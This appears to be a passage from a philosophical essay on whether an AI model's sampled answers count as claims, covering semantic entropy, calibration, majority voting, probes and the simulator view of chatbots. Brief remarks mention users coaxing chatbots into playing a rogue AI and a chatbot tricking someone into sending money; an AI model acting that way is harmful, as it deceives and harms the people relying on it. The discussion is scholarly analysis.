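When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples. For the *Fight Club* answers, the three terms are 0.367 for Fincher, 0.367 for Coppola and 0.347 for Tarantino, which add up to an entropy of 1.08. The maximum for three groups is 1.10, reached when each has a third of the answers. A model that named Fincher 95 times and Coppola 5 times would have an entropy of 0.20.

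Grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy a lot. Suppose the answers had been "Fincher" 40 times, "David Fincher" 35 times and "It was David Fincher" 25 times. The entropy over the exact strings would still be 1.08, but the semantic entropy would be zero. But grouping can go wrong. In one published example, the method flagged an answer about the launch of BSkyB's digital service as a confabulation because some samples gave the full date and others only the year.

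Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

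These results show that spread helps to predict error, but entropy is a poor candidate for what the model claimed. It would stay at 1.08 if Coppola and Fincher swapped shares, and it would be zero if the model named Coppola every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not catch consistent errors. To measure accuracy, they marked a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, as right or wrong, and they used the spread as a warning that this answer might be wrong.

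Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a simpler measure on newer models. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 130 prompts: school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with strict constraints. They drew five samples for each prompt at temperature 0.7 and computed the entropy of the final answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar to the results for semantic entropy. This similarity means little, because grouping by meaning changes almost nothing when the answers are numbers or letters. The GPT-4o figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.514 to 0.768, because the model made few mistakes.

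Five samples give only a rough picture of a distribution. Drawn from the 40/35/25 split, they would miss Fincher about 8% of the time. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two of five samples support an answer whose estimated probability is 0.58. They also found that 30% to 50% of samples were duplicates when answers were short. They propose using beam search instead, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step to produce a set of distinct answers, and weighting each answer by its probability. They proved that ten beam-search answers give a more accurate estimate than ten random samples do on average, whenever the beam-search answers cover more than about 84% of the total probability. The answers met that threshold for 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions. But beam search needs access to token probabilities, which users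 of many current reasoning models don't have.

### Whether an answer's frequency matches its accuracy

A high AUROC requires only that answers that more samples agree on tend to be right more often. Calibration is a stricter standard. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) defines a model as calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to outcomes match how often they occur. If answer frequencies are calibrated, then across the questions where the top answer has a 40% share of the samples, that answer is right 40% of the time.

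In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models a set of short factual questions, repeating each question 100 times at temperature 1. For every model, the larger the most frequent answer's share of the responses, the more often it was right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, share and accuracy were roughly equal. The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

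*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that calibration depends heavily on training. It covered more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pre-training, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between answers.

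Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes in the opposite direction. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on a certain class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows, so this model could reduce its penalty by shifting some probability away from its top answers. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training has probably made it already. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume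 that training finds the easy adjustments, and they support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it produces the first token. This is plausible for a trivia question, but not for a problem the model has yet to work through. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the answer distributions of five Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics questions. The models whose answer distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

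More recent evidence on fine-tuned models is less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. Agreement among the samples only weakly predicted whether the most frequent answer was correct, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, although its samples agreed less.

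The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement without being more accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

These findings count against the idea that answer frequencies are credences. Frequencies match accuracy best in base models, which according to Hofweber and colleagues generally have no beliefs. The match is often worse in models fine-tuned for truthfulness, which on their account may have beliefs.

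### From frequencies to credences

Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Internal activity that tracks truth, like the directions that Marks and Tegmark found, does not show that a model has beliefs or that those beliefs come in degrees. Even if a model has credences, inferring them from its answers is difficult for several reasons.

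The first obstacle is that Fincher's share of the answers depends on the temperature, which the user sets. If the model has a credence about Fincher, that credence is presumably encoded in its weights, and changing the temperature shifts Fincher's share without changing the weights. The sampling method causes the same problem. With top-p close to zero, almost any model will give the same answer repeatedly, so its consistency reflects the setting.

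Keeling and Street suggest that setting both temperature and top-p to 1 may not be arbitrary. Temperature 1 is typically used in training, so it gives the probabilities that the model learned to produce, and top-p 1 lets every token be drawn with exactly that probability. This argument is convincing for a base model, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities to earn reward, so that they are no longer simply estimates of which token comes next.

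Published studies often use other settings. Arana's team sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would raise Fincher's share to about 43%. Many current models also reject or ignore the temperature setting, so outsiders can only measure the distribution under the provider's settings.

Removing these distortions would not show that the frequencies are credences. Keeling and Street point out that no known mechanism guarantees that a model's credences are reflected in how often it gives each answer. Later work by Nakkiran and colleagues describes a mechanism that links frequency to accuracy rather than to credence. A printed table of how often it has rained on each day of the year may also be well calibrated, but nobody thinks the table has a degree of confidence about rain. Keeling and Street understand a credence as a mental state that helps explain what its owner does.

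### Three bridge principles

Perhaps one could read credences directly from the model's output probabilities, without sampling. This would require a principle connecting the two, because the probabilities belong to tokens and credences belong to propositions. Keeling and Street consider three candidates. In each, $s_X$ is a prompt, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition *X*.

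The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of the token "Yes":

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This fails because "yes" in lower case, "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, and there is no reason to ignore them.

The additive bridge principle therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, a set written $C_{\text{Yes}}$:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

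But models also give some probability to tokens that are neither affirmations nor denials, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". The totals for yes and no then add up to less than 1, so the credence comes out too low for a reason unrelated to Fincher.

The normalised bridge principle removes the irrelevant tokens by dividing by the total for yes and no:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

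Hofweber and colleagues adopt essentially this definition. Keeling and Street reject it because it ignores answers such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". These answers don't affirm the proposition, but they do express attitudes to it, so a principle that counts "Yes" for its meaning cannot consistently ignore them. If they are included, there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

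Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out so that they can compare them with the credence afterwards. But if a model answers "unsure" with probability 0.92, "yes" with 0.06 and "no" with 0.02, the formula gives it a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film, the same as the earlier model that said yes more than half the time. It seems more natural to say that the formula leaves out most of the evidence than to insist that the credence really is 0.75 and the model expresses it badly.

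Wording causes a further problem for all three principles. Rewording the question can change the probability a model gives to "Yes", and nothing identifies one wording as the right one. Keeling and Street mention that one could sample across many wordings, but they think this would need its own justification. Answer frequencies have the same problem, because over many trials at temperature 1 the frequencies of one-token answers converge on the token probabilities.

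### A distribution is not a sentence

Even if all these problems have solutions and the 40/35/25 split does give the model's credences, the split is still not a claim, because it is neither true nor false. By contrast, "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is true and "Coppola directed *Fight Club*" is false.

A defender might reply that a distribution can be closer to the truth or further from it. The Brier score of the 40/35/25 split is 0.36 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.545, compared with 0 for complete certainty in Fincher and 2 for complete certainty in Coppola. This is a reasonable way to grade credences, but a person who leans towards Fincher and says nothing has made no claim, even though their credences could be graded in the same way.

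The split is also not equivalent to the sentence "It was probably Fincher", because a 40% share makes Fincher more likely than not to be the wrong answer. "There is a 40% chance that it was Fincher" would be more accurate, but each of the hundred answers named a director without qualification. Hofweber and colleagues draw a related distinction between believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France and believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. Having a credence is therefore not the same as having a belief about probabilities, let alone stating one.

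*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, distinguishes a model's statement from its distribution of answers. It describes a test in which a model estimates how well it will do on a question before answering it. The score depends on how closely the estimate matches the share of correct answers among repeated samples. The estimate is a claim about those samples. Whether an unhedged "Fincher" misreports a divided distribution is a separate question, which arises only because the answer and the distribution differ.

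The user also never sees the distribution. She receives one name and doesn't learn that Coppola had a 35% share, so the model cannot have committed itself to her on that point. A program could sample a hundred answers and show her the tally, but then the tally would be the answer she received. She could check it like any other statement, by finding out whether the samples came out that way.

The view is more plausible as an account of what the model holds than of what it says. Keeling and Street suggest a supporting comparison with people, who tend to report figures near their actual confidence, although any single report may be a little off. If a model answers "95%" most often when asked how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, and nearly all its other answers lie between 93% and 97%, its confidence is plausibly about 95%. The answers can therefore vary between samples even if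 the model's underlying confidence is stable.

The comparison works better for percentages than for names, because reports of 93% and 97% can be scattered around 95%, but no name lies halfway between Fincher and Coppola. A person who gave Fincher a 40% chance, Coppola 35% and Tarantino 25%, and had to name one, would do best to say "Fincher" every time. Those answers would match the output of greedy decoding and reveal nothing about the 40%. Even when reports vary around a stable confidence, each is a separate claim, so someone who says "95%" on Monday and "93%" on Tuesday has made two slightly different claims.

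Incompatible answers may also mean that the model has no stable state. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes them to indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". The hundred answers cannot distinguish this from a credence of 0.4 in Fincher, because either could produce the same tally, but answers to other questions might. A model with a stable credence should accept bets on Fincher at odds that fit 40%, and its answers should split in about the same proportions when a question describes the film without naming it. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one inferred degree of belief predicts many of a model's outputs is evidence of this kind.

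## The view that the most frequent or most stable answer is the claim

Two people who each ask a model about *Fight Club* a thousand times will get the names in different orders but with nearly the same totals. The order comes from the random draws, while the totals come from the network and its sampling settings. One can therefore argue that the model's claim is the answer that keeps recurring, since an answer that appears only once reflects chance rather than the model.

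We judge people similarly. If a film critic names Fincher in ten interviews and Coppola in an eleventh, we conclude that she misspoke, not that she holds two opinions. The view also avoids a problem with treating the whole distribution as the claim, because the most frequent answer is a sentence that can be true or false. And it explains why it seems unfair to hold a model to an answer it gives once in a thousand trials.

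### Plurality, majority and stability

The view can mean any of three rules, which give different results:

- The plurality rule picks the most frequent answer, which here is Fincher.
- The majority rule requires a share of more than half, so here it picks nothing.
- The stability rule picks an answer only if its share stays above a chosen threshold, such as 80%, often under changes of wording as well as exact repeats. It also picks nothing here.

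Under the plurality rule, the model claims that Fincher directed the film, although most users who ask will read another name. The other two rules imply that it claims nothing, even though all hundred answers name a director without hedging. A defender could reply that the model is undecided, which may describe what it holds but is a strange description of what it told the user who read "Coppola".

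The majority and stability rules also depend heavily on the sampling settings. Setting top-k to 2 raises Fincher's share above half, so the model now counts as making a claim even though its weights haven't changed. Greedy decoding raises the share past every threshold. The plurality rule is less sensitive to these settings when each answer is a single token, because changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable. With longer answers, the most frequent answer can also depend on whether answers with the same meaning are counted together.

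Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a demanding stability rule to decide which facts a model knows. They ask four questions about each fact, two in each direction. For example, one can ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They sample eight answers to each question at temperature 1 and compute a grade from the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, $c_q$ and $i_q$:

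$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

The model knows the fact only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. A rule for claims would require only that the same answer be the most frequent each time, not that it be correct, since a model can claim something false. The honesty benchmark MASK similarly uses stability to test whether a model has a belief.

### Voting among samples

Engineers already use the plurality rule to make models more accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard method. The model answers the same question many times and writes out its reasoning each time. A program then discards the reasoning and delivers the most frequent final answer. If the final answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the winner is

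$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 when sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains of reasoning to agree more often than faulty ones, because different mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Their results fit this. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems was 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text made almost no difference, at 74.1%, because the model gave all its chains similar probabilities.

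Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) proved in *Best-of-∞* that, as the number of samples grows without limit, such a vote returns the most probable answer with probability 1, provided that there are finitely many possible answers and one is strictly more probable than any other. The result then depends on the model, the prompt and the settings but no longer on the draws, as the view requires. They call the winner the "majority", but its probability can be below 50%. In one of their illustrations, the answers have probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

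A vote among a few samples is still partly random. If a program takes five samples from the *Fight Club* distribution and breaks ties at random, it returns Fincher about 44% of the time, Coppola 35% and Tarantino 20%, which is hardly different from taking a single sample. Even with 100 samples, Coppola gets more votes than Fincher about a quarter of the time. The program needs more than 800 samples for Fincher to get more votes than Coppola 95% of the time.

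Komiyama and colleagues therefore let the number of samples vary. Their program keeps sampling until a Bayes factor passes a set level. The Bayes factor compares the evidence for and against the most frequent answer so far being the most probable one. On a set of mathematics problems, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three samples with this method to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. It needed fewer because the program stops early on questions where the samples quickly agree. On a question as divided as the *Fight Club* one, the program would usually run for a long time or stop at its maximum.

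### Whether a vote fixes what the system says

A system that generates several candidates doesn't have to vote on them. It can use a reward model, which is a separate network that scores answers, or ask a language model to judge which candidate is best. Komiyama and colleagues compared these methods on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with five candidates per problem from GPT-OSS-20B:

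| How the system chose among five candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 76.3% |
| Highest score from a reward model (three models tested) | 79.8% to 80.0% |
| Language model as judge (two procedures tested) | 81.3% to 82.9% |
| Most frequent answer | 85.4% |
| Always the correct answer if any candidate had it | 91.0% |

Voting did best among the practical methods, but its accuracy doesn't show that the winning answer is the model's claim. Suppose a reward model chooses an answer that only one of the five candidates gave. It would be odd to say that the system claimed the answer that the four discarded candidates shared, because the choice among candidates is part of how the system arrives at its statement.

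The same is true when the system returns the most common answer among several samples. If the most common answer among five samples happens to be "Coppola", the system's claim to the user is that Coppola directed *Fight Club*, even though the most common answer among a million samples would have been "Fincher".

A defender might point out that a committee's vote settles its position, not just its wording, so a spokesperson who announces the wrong result misreports what the committee decided. But the vote gets this authority from a rule the committee adopted in advance. A developer who builds a voting system and describes it to users may have adopted a similar rule. An ordinary chatbot generates one answer, and no rule gives authority to the answers it could have generated but didn't. For such a system, the most frequent answer is at most evidence of what the model holds.

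Voting can also improve accuracy across different models. In the limit of many samples, GPT-OSS-20B reached 90.0% on AIME 2025 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 73.0%, but a vote that combined the two reached 93.3%. The smaller model helped because it was strong on different problems. This improvement gives no reason to think that either model had been claiming the combined answer. A vote can therefore improve accuracy whether or not the samples express a single speaker's claim.

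### When the majority contradicts itself

Voting raises a further problem when an answer contains several statements. Suppose three samples each answer three yes-or-no questions about *Fight Club*:

| | Did Fincher direct it? | Did it come out in 1999? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

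Each sample is consistent, but the majority answers are that Fincher directed the film, that it came out in 1999, and that these are not both true. No sample contains all three answers, because together they are contradictory. If the model claims whatever most of its samples support, it has therefore contradicted itself.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. If a procedure can handle any consistent judgments from the voters, gives every voter equal weight and treats every proposition the same way, it can't guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments on questions connected like these.

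A designer can avoid this result by giving up one of the conditions. One option is to vote only on the first two questions and infer the third, which makes the model claim that both statements are true, although two of its three samples gave the opposite answer. Another is to vote on complete sets of answers, but each set gets one vote, so none wins. Both options are workable, but the same three samples yield different claims depending on the designer's choice, which undermines the idea that the vote uncovers a claim that was already there.

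A stability rule can avoid this conflict if its threshold is high enough. Suppose the rule accepts a statement only when more than two-thirds of the samples support it. Each accepted statement then lacks support from fewer than a third of the samples. If the rule accepted all three of the majority's conflicting answers, the samples that failed to support at least one of them would make up less than the whole. At least one sample would then have to support all three, which no consistent sample can do. For *k* separate statements and the denial that all of them are true, the same argument gives a threshold of *k*/(*k* + 1), or about 91% for a biography with ten statements.

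The drawback is that the rule often yields no claim. In the table, every majority is exactly two-thirds, so no statement passes. It is also possible for each of ten statements to pass when neither "all ten are true" nor its denial does.

### Answers that a model encodes but rarely gives

The argument from resampling assumes that a frequent answer shows the model's position. But some experiments suggest that a model can contain information favouring an answer it seldom or never generates. These experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict properties such as an answer's correctness from a model's internal activity.

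Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They called a model "consistently incorrect" on a question if it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. They also used a probe to choose one of the 30 answers. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this made little difference to accuracy on questions that the model mostly got right. On some other types of question, including those where a wrong answer dominated but the correct one occasionally appeared, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points.

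Part of that gain comes from how they sorted the questions, since a majority vote always fails when a wrong answer has more than half the samples. But a probe with no relevant information could not have picked the correct minority answer so often. Under the majority rule, the model's claim on these questions is the wrong answer, even though its internal activity helps identify the right one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for answers that never appear at all. They put about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured a model's knowledge by whether it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones:

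$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

They calculated *K* from several scores. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, which gave a higher *K* than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

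One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. In 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it.

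Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, which seems too strong. The probe's score is meant to express the probability that an answer is correct, and "Volvo Buses" scored only 0.465. That was far above the 0.024 for "BMW", but someone who thinks an answer is more likely wrong than right doesn't know it. The practical benefit was also small. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for the most frequent answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

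### Bias, recall and the limits of probing

A later experiment shows that an answer can be perfectly stable and still carry little information about the question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, which half of them did. With greedy decoding, the model answered "YES" every time. When they negated the question, it still answered "YES" nearly every time, so it affirmed both that a conclusion followed and that it did not.

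A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But most of this information was also in the model's output. The gap between the logits for "YES" and "NO" tended to be wider for valid conclusions, and this alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. A strong overall bias made the model favour "YES" every time. When Villuri and colleagues corrected for the bias with a single number, fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

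A stability rule based only on repeating the question has a serious problem, because a model that outputs yes to everything will pass at any threshold. A better rule would also require the answer to change when the correct answer does, which could be tested, for instance, with a question about a false conclusion as well as a true one.

However, the experiment does not account for the Volvo case. A constant bias towards "True" would raise the scores of all six candidates without changing their order, and *K* depends only on the order. Villuri and colleagues also used artificial yes-or-no tasks, whereas Gekhman and colleagues studied the recall of names.

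Calderon and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't require access to a model's internal activity. They gave 13 models Wikipedia passages cut off just before a fact and tested whether the models could supply it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Yet they failed the four-question test on about a quarter to a third of the facts without extended reasoning, and on 11% to 12% with it. Rewording a question made no significant difference to the overall results, but reversing its direction usually made it harder.

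Apparent hidden knowledge may therefore be knowledge that a model can recall only in certain contexts. If so, whether an answer counts as stable depends on which variations of the question are tested. A model might name the Boardwalk in nearly every sample when asked where Oasis first played, but name the wrong band in most samples when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. The first answer is stable under exact repetition and probably under rewording, but it would not count as the model's claim under a rule that also requires consistent answers to reversed questions.

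It is also uncertain what the probes detect. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task rarely did better on another than the output probabilities alone. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the internal signals of truth weaken when the input changes superficially. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether the output is true.

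Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the correctness of an answer from the model's own judgement of it. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions, and Lu asked each whether its answer was correct. Lu then compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. Even a probe fitted to correctness alone tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected correct ones. This happened in all eight tests in which a probe fitted on one subject was applied to the other. Lu selected cases of confident disagreement, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

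A probe that tracks a model's own judgments may be more useful for identifying its beliefs than one that tracks the truth, since beliefs can be false. For the same reason, it would be wrong to describe every answer such a probe favours as the model's knowledge. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model used the information when it answered.

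## The view that different samples have different speakers, or none

Asking which of a hundred answers is "the model's" claim assumes that the answers share a speaker, and some researchers deny this. A language model learns from text by a vast number of authors and can continue it in many voices, so the samples that name Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino may belong to different characters, or to nobody. If they belong to different characters, the incompatible answers are a disagreement between speakers rather than one speaker's self-contradiction.

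### One model, many characters

Shanahan and colleagues describe a base model set up for chat as a simulator. A hidden prompt describes an AI assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The network then computes how the text would plausibly continue, usually with something such an assistant would say. The conversation is added to this text, so the character can change along the way. Users have been able to coax chatbots into playing a rejected lover or a rogue AI because both are stock figures in the training text.

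Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied one part in advance. It maintains what they call a superposition, a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and never commits to a single one. Each new token rules some characters out. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which each yes or no narrows the range of objects, but the model never picks one, so a regenerated reply can name a different object. They argue that a conversation narrows the range of characters in the same way.

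The game gives this view less support than the analogy suggests. A human host who never chose an object and made up answers as he went along would be cheating, but he would still be one person. So if a regenerated reply names a different object, that doesn't show whether one character or several played the game. The secret object also exists only within the game, whereas the training text contains the name of the director of *Fight Club*, and the weights may encode it before anyone asks. Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy: having the model record its object in a hidden monologue. A reasoning model could do this in its chain of thought, and its regenerated replies should then name the same object as long as the note stays in its input.

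They also hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, not even simulated ones, and that a base model has no true voice behind its roles. So "Fincher" cannot be what the model really thinks and "Coppola" a slip. Only the characters have beliefs, and only within the role-play. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. On their account, the model is playing a helpful and knowledgeable person from 2018, who would believe that.

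### Speakers that take shape during sampling

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy version of this situation. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believes a set of propositions *A*, another believes a different set *B*, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

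The trained model distinguished the types of author. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an *A* author, 33% with a *B* author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal activity halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for *A* articles, 89% of its output consisted of *A* propositions. Two articles from this model may contradict each other even though each is coherent. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, and that we shouldn't expect a whole model to have a belief about a proposition on which its sources disagree.

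A real author has beliefs before writing, but in sampling, according to Andreas, information about the speaker enters the text gradually as the program draws tokens. His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next token happens to be "sentient", the model has to continue as someone who believes that root vegetables are sentient would, although nothing had committed it to such an author before that draw.

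If *s* stands for the possible speakers, the answer distribution is an average over them:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{question})\, P(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{question})$$

The model could produce the 40/35/25 split by imitating three kinds of speaker, each certain of a different director, 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. It could equally do so by imitating one kind of speaker who is unsure and names each director at those rates. Further questions might distinguish these cases, because in the toy encyclopedia one *A* proposition predicts other *A* propositions that are logically unrelated to it. If the samples that name Coppola also gave unusual answers about unrelated films, that would suggest a different speaker. If they differed from the other samples only about *Fight Club* and what follows from it, a single badly informed speaker would explain them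 just as well.

This account fits awkwardly with ordinary assertion, in which people say what they already believe. If drawing the word "Coppola" helps to create the character who believes that Coppola directed the film, the word cannot have expressed that character's belief, because the character did not yet exist. The character's later statements, for instance about Coppola's other films, fit the ordinary pattern better than the answer does.

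### Disagreement, or no claim at all

If the characters are real enough to make claims, then "Fincher" and "Coppola" are the answers of two characters who disagree, and one of them is wrong, but neither has contradicted himself. This view makes good sense when the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking. A base model that continues the words "My favourite film is" will produce different people's favourites in different samples, and it would be silly to call it inconsistent.

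The view makes less sense for the *Fight Club* answers, which all read as if the same polite assistant had written them. To be informative, it needs a way to tell characters apart other than by the disputed answer. If a character who believes that Coppola made the film automatically counted as different from one who believes that Fincher did, no character could ever contradict itself from one sample to another. The view would then be true by definition and would explain nothing.

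The more radical conclusion is that the model makes no claim at all. An actor who announces on stage that the bridge has collapsed is not telling the audience about a real bridge. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as always playing a part, so perhaps it never asserts anything. But a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, whereas a user who asks who directed a film has not agreed to a fiction and will rely on the reply. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about actions when they remark that, if a chatbot tricks someone into sending money, it is little consolation that it was only playing a role.

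A man who poses as a doctor also plays a role, and he still makes claims to his patients, so playing a role is compatible with making claims. The comparison is imperfect because the impostor has beliefs and intentions behind the act, which the simulator is supposed to lack. Whether a chatbot's answers are claims then depends on whether the role itself, or anything behind it, can be a speaker.

### Candidates for the speaker

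When Shanahan and colleagues asked ChatGPT about its use of "I", it replied that the word sometimes meant the instance in the conversation and sometimes ChatGPT as a whole. Philosophers have since proposed several other candidates for what the word refers to. In the abstract for a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to attribute these states based on behaviour without deciding whether they are genuine. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this decision can't be postponed indefinitely, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to learn more about its user.

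Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates and report why Chalmers rejects the most obvious one, the model itself. He argues that a model defined by its weights is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation as the thing we talk to seems to, and that it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent set of beliefs to fit it. If the weights were the speaker, the same speaker would have contradicted itself by naming both Fincher and Coppola.

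The hardware is no better a candidate for the speaker. A provider may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many users' conversations at once. If the hardware were the speaker, whether two samples had the same speaker would depend on which machine happened to be free.

One candidate for the speaker is the conversation instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman favour this candidate. Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists, who hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They expect an instance to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals its prompt sets, but they don't think a similar description would predict the model's behaviour across all its conversations. On this view,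 two people who ask about *Fight Club* in separate chats are talking to two speakers, who disagree if they give different names.

Regenerating a reply is more complicated because both replies continue the same conversation. The two instances share everything up to the question and differ only afterwards. It is as if someone had copied a person mid-conversation and each copy had then given its own answer. Both copies are responsible for what the person said before the split, but neither gave the other's answer.

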